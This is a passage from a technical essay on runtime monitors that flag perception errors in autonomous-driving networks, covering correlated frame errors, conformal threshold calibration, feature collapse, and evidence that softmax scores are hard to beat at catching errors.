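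Popov and Strigini explain when such a shortcut is reasonable. To test a computer's protection against cosmic rays, engineers can expose it to stronger radiation of the same kind, which produces more faults but probably not different ones. But when they insert artificial bugs into software, a checker's success with those may be unrelated to its success with real bugs. A detector's misses seem closer to software bugs than to faults caused by cosmic rays, because artificial fog can cause errors unlike those the detector makes on a clear street.

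### Why video frames count for less

The calculation assumes independent errors, but successive video frames are nearly identical. If a detector misses a pedestrian for three seconds at ten frames a second, it makes 30 errors, and the monitor will probably catch either nearly all of them or nearly none. The 60 errors from two such pedestrians therefore provide little more evidence than two independent errors would.

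A standard statistical correction divides the number of errors by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 30 and a correlation of 0.9, the 60 errors are equivalent to 60/27.1, or about 2.2, independent errors. A team should therefore count separate encounters with pedestrians.

Long runs of misses are also more dangerous than isolated ones. Salvi and colleagues consider a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software retains the stopped vehicle through brief gaps in detection but loses it after nine missed frames in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If misses were independent, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, fourteen in a row would almost never happen. Such a run becomes plausible when one cause, such as glare, persists across the frames.

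### Measuring harm as well as errors

Guerin and colleagues propose three measures that can take such consequences into account. They give each outcome a safety score, S, and a mission score, M, which reflects how well the vehicle does its job. Each measure is an average over the test data:

| Measure | Definition | With the simplest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | S with the monitor − S without it | Share of frames with an error and an alarm |
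| Residual hazard | S with a perfect network − S with the real network and monitor | Share of frames with an error and no alarm |
| Availability cost | M without the monitor − M with it | Share of frames with an alarm and no error |

In the simplest scoring, S is 0 for an error without an alarm, M is 0 for a false alarm, and each is 1 otherwise. Residual hazard is then the probability of a silent failure, and coverage is the safety gain divided by the error rate. For the monitor with 40 percent coverage, the safety gain is 0.0004 and the residual hazard is 0.0006.

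A monitor's results can change a lot when it is scored by accidents instead of by frames. Guerin and colleagues simulated a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars in 53 runs, most of them with disturbances such as smoke, rain or sun flare. The monitor checked for low image contrast and for boxes that appeared suddenly. When it was scored by frame, its safety gain was 0.187 and its residual hazard was 0.060, a coverage of 76 percent. When it was scored by accidents, both values were 0.075, so it prevented only half of the collisions. Its availability cost rose from 0.065 to 0.8, because any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

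In another test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing zone. The monitor removed about 80 percent of the hazard when candidate zones were scored separately, but only about a third when the score was based on the zone the drone finally selected. Rejecting a safe zone can be dangerous if no other is available, and a monitor that does this often enough has a negative safety gain.

### What a benchmark AUROC leaves out

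The AUROC on an OOD benchmark measures how well a monitor's suspicion scores separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones. It does not take the network's errors into account. A monitor that scores every unfamiliar image above every familiar one has a perfect AUROC of 1. But if all the detector's misses occur on familiar images, a threshold between the two groups flags none of them, so the monitor's coverage is zero.

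*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* measured how well a perfect OOD monitor would catch a network's errors, using two network designs and 27 collections of unfamiliar images. Images of new classes favoured the monitor, because the network was bound to misclassify all of them. The monitor still missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in most of these cases, because the network also misclassified some familiar images. It caught a smaller share of the errors when the unfamiliar images had an altered appearance or were designed to fool the network. That share would probably be smaller still in a car that sees mostly familiar streets.

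The choice of benchmark also affects which monitor looks best. Of the six monitors tested, the box monitor by Henzinger and colleagues clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not have the same lead at catching unfamiliar images.

An AUROC computed on the network's errors is more relevant, but it averages over all thresholds, including many that are unusable in a car. Suppose half of the errors score higher than every correct frame and the other half score like correct frames. The AUROC is then 0.75, and coverage is about 50 percent at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. If the scores of errors and correct frames instead follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, the AUROC can also be 0.75, but coverage at the same false-alarm rate is only about 2 percent.

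### Setting the threshold from past errors

A team can use the errors it has collected to choose a threshold with a guaranteed miss rate. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for doing this in warning systems for cars and robots. The method requires past and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to occur in any order.

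Suppose the team has stored the suspicion scores of 59 past errors. A new error's score is then equally likely to take any of 60 ranks. If the team sets the threshold at the third-lowest stored score, the monitor misses the new error only if its score is among the lowest three of the 60, which has a probability of 3/60, or 5 percent.

Luo and colleagues prove a general bound for their method:

miss rate ≤ ε + 1/(1 + M)

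Here M is the number of past errors and ε is a tolerance the engineers choose. To guarantee a miss rate of 5 percent without raising an alarm every time, the method needs more than 19 past errors. The researchers found that about 30 were enough in practice to keep false alarms low.

The method needs fewer errors than the direct test because it guarantees less. A monitor with a miss rate of 5 percent has a 21 percent chance of catching 30 errors out of 30, so a perfect result on 30 errors is weak evidence that a monitor's miss rate is below 5 percent. The conformal guarantee covers only the average miss rate over all the sets of past errors the team might have collected. In the example with 59 scores, about 43 percent of those sets would lead to a threshold with a true miss rate above 5 percent, and the rest would have miss rates low enough to keep the average within 5 percent. A team that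 needs confidence in one particular threshold still has to test it on new errors.

The guarantee also does not limit false alarms. If the detector's features are the same for a street with a half-hidden pedestrian as for an empty one, the monitor's scores will be the same. To catch 95 percent of such errors, the monitor would have to raise an alarm on about 95 percent of ordinary frames. Calibration therefore reveals this problem through a high rate of false alarms, provided the past errors include such cases.

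In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) applied the method to a simulated aircraft that steered along a runway by camera. The network had been trained on 40,000 images of clear mornings and was then run in rain, snow and darkness. To avoid counting correlated frames, they used only the first serious error in each run. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. The miss rate stayed within the bound at every setting, and the monitor raised almost no false alarms even with a bound of 5 percent.

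Calibration and test runs came from the same mix of weather. When conditions differ, Sinha and colleagues add a term to the bound, the total variation distance between the distributions of errors during calibration and in use. This is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give the same event. If a fifth of the errors in use are of a kind that never occurred during calibration, the distance can be 0.2, and a 5 percent bound becomes 25 percent. The team cannot calculate this distance from its calibration data alone. A new camera, a first winter or a retrained detector can change the errors, and then the team needs to collect new errors and recalibrate.

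Even without such a change, a miss rate of 5 percent is an average, and the rate at night may be much higher. A team can calibrate separately for day and night if it has enough errors from each. The guarantee also applies to each error individually, so it allows many misses to occur together. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to a driver who rarely faces more than one emergency, but more to a company with a large fleet. In two driving datasets, they found no strong correlation between misses.

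## Why can shared features hide the same input from both?

If the primary network's backbone computes the same features for two images, the output head returns the same result for both, and a monitor that reads those features gives both the same score. This holds whether the monitor uses a Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours, a box or a small trained network.

### Equal features, equal scores

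Let h be the backbone and z = h(x) the feature vector of an input x. The suspicion score is g(h(x)), where g is any scoring rule. If h(x₁) = h(x₂), then x₁ and x₂ have the same score.

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, (a, b), and the backbone keeps only a as its feature. Among training inputs without a pedestrian, a and b are uncorrelated, and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A monitor that uses both numbers would give the input (0, 5) a squared Mahalanobis distance of 25, which is extremely unusual. A monitor that uses only the feature gives it a distance of 0, the same as for the ordinary input (0, 0).

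Real features are rarely exactly equal, but they can overlap so much that a monitor has little to go on. Information theory covers this case with the data-processing inequality. Let E record whether the network is wrong on a frame, X the image, Z the features and S the monitor's score. The mutual information I(E; Z) measures how much knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about E on average. Because the backbone computes Z from X and the monitor computes S from Z,

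I(E; S) ≤ I(E; Z) ≤ I(E; X).

Each step of processing can lose information about the error, but no step can add any.

The same reasoning limits the alarms directly. The probability of an alarm cannot differ between frames with an error and frames without one by more than the total variation distance between the two distributions of features, so

coverage − false-alarm rate ≤ total variation distance.

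If the distance is 0.3 and the team accepts a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, no monitor that reads these features can exceed 30.1 percent coverage. If the distance is 0, the monitor does no better than raising alarms at random.

These limits apply only to a monitor that receives no input besides these features. Such a monitor can still catch the output head's mistakes, such as a low score for a pedestrian whom the features represent clearly.

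### When the lost information matters

Suppose that a measures how much of a standing person's outline is in view, b measures the brightness of the image, and the network reports a pedestrian when a is above 2. The network correctly reports no pedestrian for both (0, 0) and (0, 5), since brightness does not indicate whether a person is present. Ignoring brightness makes the network more robust, and a monitor that also ignores it avoids a false alarm on (0, 5) and a needless stop.

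Now let b measure the low, rounded outline of a crouching person, which rarely appears in the training images. The input (0, 5) then contains a pedestrian and (0, 0) does not. The network reports an empty road for both, and the monitor rates both as equally ordinary. The problem arises when h(x₁) = h(x₂) but the correct answers differ, so Ω(x₁) ≠ Ω(x₂). The network gives both inputs the same answer, so it must be wrong on at least one of them.

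The monitor could still raise an alarm on both inputs. Whether it should depends on how common errors are among frames with the same features. If half of those frames contain a crouching person, the monitor raises one false alarm for each error it catches, and engineers would probably accept that. If one frame in 1,000 does, it raises 999 false alarms for each error it catches. Shared features are most dangerous when rare errors have the same features as many ordinary frames.

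An input that someone has altered to mislead the network can also look normal to a monitor that reads the same features.

### Why training discards information

A classifier is trained to give the correct class a high probability, and its backbone can drop information that does not help with this without making training performance worse. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects networks that learn from a single kind of image, such as microscope slides or satellite photographs. It divides each input into class information and domain information, which includes the camera, textures and general style. If the domain information is much the same for every class, it does not help the network choose between classes, so training does little to preserve it.

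Suppose the network reduces the two-number input to a single feature z = ua + vb and computes a logit wz. Training minimises the classification loss plus a penalty, (λ/2)(u² + v² + w²), which keeps the weights small. If b averages 0 and varies independently of both a and the class, any v other than 0 adds noise to the logit and raises the penalty. The best value of v is therefore 0, so after training even a huge change in b does not change z. Yang and colleagues give a similar derivation for linear models with more dimensions.

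They found a similar pattern in deep networks. After a ResNet-50 had learned six classes of colon tissue, its 2,048 features varied in only about five independent directions. On six of the eight datasets, the number of directions was close to the number of classes. The exceptions were photographs of rocks and of household waste, where images of the same class look very different. None of the datasets contains road scenes, but these are also quite varied, so a driving network may lose less information than the colon tissue network did.

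Some of this loss is deliberate. Engineers often train on randomly cropped and recoloured copies of each image so that the network learns to ignore such changes. As *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* points out, a network built to give the same answer when appearance changes is poorly suited to detecting that change. Training can also make a network discard relevant evidence and rely instead on a spurious correlation, a cue that merely accompanied the right answer in the training images.

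The result can be feature collapse, in which a network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two clouds of points on a plane, one for each class, surrounded by a grid of unrelated points. An ordinary network trained to separate the clouds squashed the whole plane onto a line, and one point far from both clouds ended up on top of a class.

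Deep kernel learning puts a Gaussian process on top of a network's features. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that becomes less certain as an input moves away from the training data, which should make it a good monitor. However, the training objective includes a penalty that shrinks when features lie close together, which directly encourages collapse. One such model, trained on CIFAR-10, separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.498, about the same as chance.

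In neural collapse, the features of each training class tend to shrink towards a single point late in training. Feature collapse, which is easily confused with it, concerns where other inputs land. Tight clusters could even help a monitor by leaving more empty space between classes, provided that the backbone sends unfamiliar inputs into that space. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) cites work in which strong class separation helped, but notes that the same compression may leave features too uniform to generalise. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tightened the clusters of a CIFAR-10 network and found that accuracy rose while the average AUROC for unfamiliar images fell from 0.948 to 0.937. That is a small difference on one small dataset, so it remains unclear whether tighter clusters help or harm a monitor.

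### Making the backbone keep more

The best-known remedy forces the backbone to preserve distances, at least roughly. For any two inputs, the distance between their features has to satisfy

K₁ · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(h(x₁), h(x₂)) ≤ K₂ · d(x₁, x₂),

with both constants above zero. The lower limit rules out feature collapse, because different inputs can no longer have the same features. The upper limit prevents a tiny change in the image from causing a large change in the features.

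Engineers usually aim for this by combining spectral normalisation with residual connections. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch distances by rescaling the layer's weights according to their largest stretch factor. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes x + r(x). If r stretches distances by at most a factor of 0.5, two inputs that are 4 apart end up between 2 and 6 apart and cannot merge. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. After ten such layers, the lower limit is 0.5¹⁰ of the original distance, or about a thousandth.

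With this kind of constraint, van Amersfoort and colleagues' Gaussian process reached an AUROC of 0.959 instead of 0.498. Not all of this gain can be attributed to the constraint, because the unconstrained model also used an older type of backbone without residual connections. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, simplified the approach by training an ordinary classifier with both the constraint and residual connections, then fitting a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and treating low density as suspicious. When a network trained on CIFAR-10 had to detect images of house numbers as unfamiliar, this method reached an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.944 for a softmax score from an ordinary network. In another test, the features of clothing overlapped with those of digits in two older networks that had neither the constraint nor residual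 connections, but not in a ResNet-18 that had both.

A monitor can instead leave the network unchanged and read an earlier layer. If no connection skips past that layer, it contains at least as much information about the image as any later layer, because the network computes the later layers from it. But much of this information is irrelevant to the task. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, choose the layer by measuring what share of the variation in each layer's features lies within classes, and how accurately one can classify images by picking the class with the nearest average feature. They take the most accurate layer in which that share is still above 0.2, compress its features and fit a statistical model to them.

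In one illustration, a network has learned only cats and dogs. In an early layer, a mouse's features are still far from a cat's, but by the last layer the difference has vanished and the network confidently labels the mouse a cat. In the experiment with digits and clothing, reading an earlier layer raised the AUROC of VGG-16, an older network without residual connections, from 0.93 to 1.0. A ResNet-18 already had an AUROC of 0.99, and neither reading an earlier layer nor using spectral normalisation changed it. All of these tests used small images.

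Yang and colleagues instead train the network to predict part of the features of the foundation model DINOv2 while it learns its classes. They first remove the directions that separate the classes from those features. The network doesn't need DINOv2 after training. With a threshold that catches 95 percent of images from a different domain, the Mahalanobis monitor's false-alarm rate fell from 26 to 14 percent. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes from the same domain, it fell from 70 to 59 percent, which is still far too high to use. DINOv2's own features did even worse on those new classes, at 81 percent, probably because of label blindness, the lack of class distinctions in features learned without labels.

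### Doubts about the remedies

Spectral normalisation helps features preserve the distance between inputs, but that distance is the ordinary one between pixel values. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, suspect that it is not meaningful for images. A distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 25 high occupies 250 of the roughly two million pixels in a high-definition frame. Removing the pedestrian changes the image less than a slight change of light does, so a backbone can satisfy the lower limit on feature distance and still give the frames with and without the pedestrian almost the same features.

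The experimental results are also mixed. In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) confirmed that distance constraints reduce feature collapse, but attributed most of the effect to the residual connections. The constraints improved detection of unfamiliar images on simple tasks but made no significant difference on harder ones. They also made the networks less accurate when the images' appearance changed. For example, after learning from plain digits, a network that had to keep information about colour did worse on coloured ones. Training the network to reconstruct its input from its features, a different remedy, did not prevent collapse.

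*Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) likewise reports little difference between a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation and one without. This may be partly because the experiment used a stretch limit of 3, and the calculation for residual layers gives no lower limit on distance when the stretch limit is above 1. Most modern backbones already have residual connections, so an engineer who adds spectral normalisation to one should probably expect little benefit.

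A backbone that keeps more information can also make a monitor better at spotting odd images without making it better at spotting errors. Postels and colleagues tested this with a network that labels every pixel of a simulated street. They trained it on midday scenes and tested it at dusk and in rain. The softmax score separated correctly labelled pixels from wrongly labelled ones with an AUROC of 0.854. Mukhoti and colleagues' feature density reached 0.467, slightly worse than chance. A density score reflects all the information in the features, including plenty that has no bearing on whether a prediction is right.

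### How much real features leave out

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* most directly measures what classifiers' features lack. The researchers took four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and computed their features for familiar images and for three collections of unfamiliar ones. They then trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to tell familiar from unfamiliar images from these features, and tested it on further images of both kinds.

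A real monitor does not have this advantage, because engineers cannot show it the unfamiliar images it will meet. The oracle's AUROC is therefore an estimate of the ceiling for any monitor that reads the same features, and the paper treats the gap between this AUROC and 1 as irreducible error. (The ceiling is not strict, since a more flexible classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot.)

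On the harder collections, the oracle could not clearly separate the two groups, and its performance improved very slowly with network size. The largest network tested was ViT-G/14, the biggest DINOv2 model, which was trained on images gathered across the internet. Its irreducible error was still over 5 percent, which means an AUROC below 0.95, when the unfamiliar images were photographs of objects outside the 1,000 classes. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, even an AUROC of 0.95 means catching only about 22 percent of unfamiliar images at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

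A smaller experiment shows how the overlap comes about. Researchers trained a ResNet-18 to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95 percent accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance barely separated dogs from the familiar classes, with an AUROC of 0.537. The features that distinguish a cat from a truck presumably fit a dog too, and nothing in training required the network to learn how cats differ from dogs. This confusion would be harmless in a car that brakes for any animal.

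A small network trained only on cars and trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks, with scores that matched those of real trucks. Across 14 large networks and three collections of unfamiliar images, a softmax threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar images also accepted 66.5 percent of unfamiliar ones on average. The energy score and two other logit scores accepted more than 60 percent. Meanwhile, familiar photographs that showed objects from several classes often got uncertain scores.

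The researchers also tried several common fixes:

| Fix | What happened |
|---|---|
| Combining features with logits, as ViM does | No consistent gain over using either alone |
| Measuring uncertainty about the network's weights | The uncertainty shrank as training data grew, and detection got worse |
| Adding a class for "anything else" | It worked only for objects like the examples used in training |
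| Modelling the density of familiar data | Models that fitted the familiar data better were often worse at detection |
| Outlier exposure | Better detection of most new classes, but lower accuracy |

One network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an additional class for anything else that used cups and skyscrapers as examples. It then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice, which are closer to porcupines.

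Outlier exposure trains the network to be uncertain about a large set of unrelated images. For a CIFAR-10 network, it improved the detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the images used for the exposure. The network's accuracy dropped by more than 10 percent on familiar objects altered by, for example, blur, fog or noise. This trade-off is bad for a car, which encounters fog and blur far more often than new kinds of object.

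All these experiments test whether a monitor can recognise unfamiliar images. They show that real features overlap, but do not measure how often the pedestrians a detector misses have the features of an empty road.

### Present in the features, but not found

A monitor can fail even when the features contain the information it needs. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with a variance of 1, and an unfamiliar object raises one of them by 3. A detector that uses only the raised feature has an AUROC of 0.98 for distinguishing inputs with the object from those without it. The Mahalanobis distance reaches only about 0.67 because it adds up the deviations in all 100 features, and random variation in the other 99 largely masks the shift.

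*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found this effect in real networks. Using the unfamiliar images themselves to choose the most informative directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one collection of unfamiliar images made the monitor worse at detecting other collections, so engineers cannot rely on a single choice of directions for all of them. Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that training often weakens information without erasing it. In 38 of 40 tests on ordinarily trained networks, unfamiliar images still had larger feature values outside the main class directions than familiar images did.

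Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, measured the gap between information that is present and information that a monitor finds. The study covers 19 settings with images, text and scanned documents. In each, a linear reader learned from labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, while the detectors learned only from familiar ones. (The reader used 77 numbers that describe how a network's features change when parts of the network are disturbed. Some detectors used these numbers and others used the features themselves.) The reader's AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 1.00. A selection of the results shows how much the gap varied:

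| Unfamiliar inputs | Reader with labels | Best detector without labels |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers, for a CIFAR-10 network | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Résumés, for a document network | 0.992 | 0.888 |
| Scientific papers, for a document network | 0.959 | 0.862 |
| Posts on Mac hardware, for a newsgroup network | 0.882 | 0.595 |

For inputs very different from the training data, the gap was often close to zero. For most of the more similar inputs, it was between 0.02 and 0.10, and for the posts on Mac hardware it reached 0.287. Balachandran first reported that the gap grows steadily as unfamiliar inputs become more similar to familiar ones, but withdrew this claim after finding that the measure of similarity was itself a detection score. With an independent measure, the correlation almost disappeared.

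The explanation is the same as in the example with 100 features. If the unfamiliar inputs differ from the familiar ones by a shift in their average features, a Mahalanobis detector responds to the size of the shift relative to normal variation, not its direction. Familiar data don't show the direction of the shift, so a detector fitted only to them can't be tuned to it.

A large gap can also indicate a faulty test. In one document benchmark, a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance, while the reader scored a perfect 1.000. The supposedly unfamiliar class, office memos, had been part of the training data, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the networks, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911.

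In a car, the two kinds of failure need different repairs. If the features lack the information, the monitor needs another source, such as an earlier layer, a different backbone or a second sensor. If the information is present, labelled examples of the detector's own misses may be enough to train the monitor to use it. To find out which case applies, a team can train a simple classifier on the features of frames with and without a missed pedestrian, then test it on new drives. Success shows that the features contain useful information about misses of that kind. Failure is harder to interpret, because the classifier may be too simple or the examples too few.

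## Do monitors that reuse features catch the network's own errors?

Monitors that reuse a classifier's features or outputs catch many of its errors. One of the simplest, the softmax score, is hard to beat on familiar images. Finding objects that a detector has missed is much more difficult. In one driving experiment, a monitor that caught 95 percent of the frames with a missed object also raised false alarms on 76 percent of the other frames.

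### Unfamiliar images or errors

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* compares six monitors on how well they recognise unfamiliar images and on how well they catch the network's errors. It uses two network designs, each trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers. Testing each trained network with nine sets of unfamiliar images gives 54 tests. Three of the sets contain new classes, three contain images with altered brightness, blur or coarser pixels, and three contain images altered to fool the network.

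Two of the monitors, the Mahalanobis distance and Henzinger and colleagues' box monitor, read features. The other four are the softmax and energy scores, each with and without ReAct, a method that clips unusually large feature values before the network computes its logits. The box monitor needs no threshold. For the other five, the researchers picked the threshold that best balanced caught cases against false alarms. This requires knowing the correct answers, so these monitors would probably do worse on the road.

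The monitors ranked differently at catching errors than at detecting OOD inputs. The box monitor had a clear lead only at catching errors, where the benefit of ReAct was also easiest to see. A team that chose its monitor with a standard OOD test could therefore have rejected the options that suited it best.

A monitor can detect every altered image and still miss most of the network's errors. One network labelled 93.7 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 55.2 percent after a strong increase in brightness. Suppose a monitor flags every brightened image and no others. In a test with 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 brightened images, it catches 448 of the network's 511 errors, or 88 percent, and raises 552 false alarms. If only one image in 100 is brightened, the same monitor catches about 7 percent of the errors, because nearly all of them occur on ordinary images.

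The researchers also found an easy way to improve a monitor, which is to fit it only to the training images that the network classifies correctly. Engineers usually fit it to all of them. One CIFAR-10 network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to lie far from the rest of their class, which made the boxes much larger. Leaving such images out raised the average share of errors that a simple box monitor caught from 75 to 77 percent, while the share of alarms that were justified stayed at about 68 percent.

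That 68 percent depends on how common errors are in the test. If the network erred on half the test images, that figure would correspond to a false-alarm rate of about 36 percent. With one error per 1,000 frames, the same monitor would raise roughly 470 false alarms for each error it caught.

### Why softmax is hard to beat

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger comparison, known as FD-Shifts, of 13 scores that researchers in separate fields had developed and rarely tested against each other. The comparison uses six image collections, including wild animals and tissue samples. Some tests used familiar images, while others used damaged images, new subtypes of known classes, or entirely new classes.

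AUROC can mislead when a method changes the network as well as the monitor. If a new training procedure makes the network make additional errors that are easy to spot, the monitor's AUROC goes up although the system is worse. Jaeger and colleagues therefore measured the error rate among the images that the monitor accepts, averaged over all thresholds. Suppose a network labels four images and gets one wrong. If the monitor ranks the mislabeled image as most likely to be wrong, the error rate is 0 when it accepts one, two or three images and 1/4 when it accepts all four, an average of 0.06. If it ranks that image as least likely to be wrong, the rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, an average of 0.52.

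No method beat softmax scores across the full range of tests. (The best softmax score sometimes came from averaging the network's output over 50 runs with randomly disabled neurons, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout.) The table compares the plain softmax score with the Mahalanobis distance on the same type of network, a vision transformer:

| Test | Error rate among accepted images, softmax | Error rate among accepted images, Mahalanobis |
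|---|---|---|
| Wild animals, familiar conditions | 8.6% | 18.8% |
| Objects of known classes, new subtypes | 10.5% | 15.9% |
| CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise and similar damage | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10 network, images of new classes | 20.8% | 18.5% |
| House-number network, photographs of objects | 5.3% | 4.9% |

The Mahalanobis distance did better only when the images showed new classes. Methods from out-of-distribution research had the clearest advantage when those classes were very different from the training data, which is the least typical case for a car.

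Which monitor performs better can depend on the measure. ConfidNet, the add-on that learns to predict the probability of the correct class, had a higher AUROC than softmax with Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But dropout also made the network more accurate, so the system with dropout had fewer errors among accepted images on both datasets.

Rounding can make softmax look like a worse monitor than it is. When many images have top probabilities very close to 1, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to exactly 1, and the monitor can no longer rank those images. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this affected 82 percent of images and reduced the AUROC for catching errors from 0.949 to 0.859. Some published gains over softmax may partly reflect this rounding.

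Later studies largely agree. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) found that popular methods for detecting unfamiliar images often make it harder to separate a network's right answers from its wrong ones. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) also found that simple probability scores caught errors on familiar images best, for both older networks and vision transformers. In the older networks, scores based on feature geometry became more competitive as the images became less familiar. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites careful evaluations in which elaborate scores rarely outperformed simple ones at catching errors.

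Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also looked for a way to choose a monitor without any unfamiliar images. They measured how tightly a network's training features cluster and how well the clusters line up with the weights of the output head, then used these measurements to predict which monitors would do well. A method fitted on one network design also worked on another. It reduced the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55 to 80 percent compared with always using the best single monitor.

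The success of softmax counts against a simple argument against sharing, since a softmax monitor shares everything with the network except a threshold. It probably works because many errors on familiar images occur where two classes are almost equally probable, and the softmax output directly measures how close their probabilities are. Suppose a network has one feature, with two equally common classes centred at −2 and 2 and a variance of 1 in each. An image at 0.1 is 1.9 from the nearest centre and an image at 4 is 2.0 away, so a Mahalanobis monitor gives them similar scores. The top probability is 0.60 for the image at 0.1 and almost exactly 1 for the image at 4, so softmax correctly identifies the first as the doubtful one.

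### Missed objects in laser scans

Yatbaz and colleagues tested whether their add-on monitor could catch objects missed by CenterPoint, a laser-scan detector that they kept frozen. A missed object may leave no box for a monitor to score. The data came from nuScenes, which contains 1,000 20-second driving scenes labeled at two frames a second. The researchers trained the monitor on 560 scenes, chose its settings using another 140, and tested it on a further 150.

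A frame counted as an error if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. An object counted as missed if there was no box of the right class within 3 metres of it, so some "misses" were objects the detector found but misplaced or misclassified. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 (about 15 percent) contained an error.

| Monitor | AUROC | False-alarm rate when catching 95% of errors |
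|---|---|---|
| Detector's highest confidence score | 0.436 | 0.957 |
| Distance to the 50 nearest error-free training frames | 0.617 | 0.874 |
| Learned monitor, single frame | 0.686 | 0.818 |
| Learned monitor, four frames | 0.704 | 0.759 |

At the setting in the last row, the monitor catches about 872 of the 918 error frames and raises about 3,870 false alarms, so four out of five alarms are false. If it is set to catch only half the errors, the false-alarm rate drops to 23.9 percent of error-free frames. When set to catch 99 percent of errors, every version of the monitor raises an alarm on more than 90 percent of error-free frames. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present the monitor as one source of evidence among several rather than as a standalone safety mechanism.

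The features still carry some information about the network's errors. When the monitor catches 80 percent of errors, it also flags 50.2 percent of error-free frames, a difference of about 30 percentage points. Allowing for sampling error, the total variation distance between the features of frames with and without errors is therefore at least 0.30. It could be much larger, because this monitor may not use all the information in the features.

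The monitor reads five statistics per channel, which summarize the whole scan very coarsely. Suppose a channel has 10,000 cells and a missed pedestrian raises ten of them by 3. The channel's mean rises by 0.003, and its 5th and 95th percentiles barely move. The maximum may change, but not if a car elsewhere already produces a higher value. The researchers chose these statistics to limit the monitor's computation, so the weak result does not establish that the detector has lost the information about the pedestrian.

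The learned monitor may be recognising busy streets, where misses are more likely, without detecting any trace of the missed object. A high confidence score is itself a weak sign of a miss (AUROC 0.564), probably because high scores are more common on busy streets. A monitor that only counts detected objects would be a useful comparison, but the baselines did not include one.

The choice of layers mattered more than their number. Yatbaz and colleagues read the detector at two points in the backbone and one in the neck:

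| Layers that the monitor reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Early backbone | 0.661 |
| Middle backbone | 0.694 |
| Neck | 0.637 |
| Early and middle backbone | 0.704 |
| All three | 0.692 |

The neck's weak result is consistent with later layers discarding information that a monitor could use. The finer detail in early layers cannot fully explain the results, because the middle layer is coarser than the early one and did better. Adding the neck to the other two layers lowered the AUROC even though adding a layer cannot remove information, so the learned monitor evidently used the available information less well.

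Giving the monitor several frames helped only a little. With all three layers, the AUROC was 0.679 for one frame, 0.694 for two and 0.697 for eight. The monitor could also predict errors 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as current ones, with an AUROC of 0.687. This may not be early warning, since a detector that misses a pedestrian now often still misses them 1.5 seconds later.

These results come from one detector and one dataset. The best monitor's AUROC varied by only about 0.003 between training runs, but it fell from 0.736 on the 140 scenes used to choose settings to 0.704 on the test scenes. Differences between the scenes probably explain part of that gap.

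Salvi and colleagues' monitors, which use the weather and other conditions instead of the network's features, allow a rough comparison. For dangerous misses of a vehicle ahead, the best one caught about 85 percent but raised false alarms on 77 percent of frames. The laser-scan monitor had a false-alarm rate of 50 percent when catching 80 percent of errors, and 64 percent when catching 90 percent. This suggests that features provide useful information beyond the general conditions. However, the sensors, detectors and errors all differed, and Salvi and colleagues' figures imply only about 13 dangerous misses.

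### A rule for the detector's output

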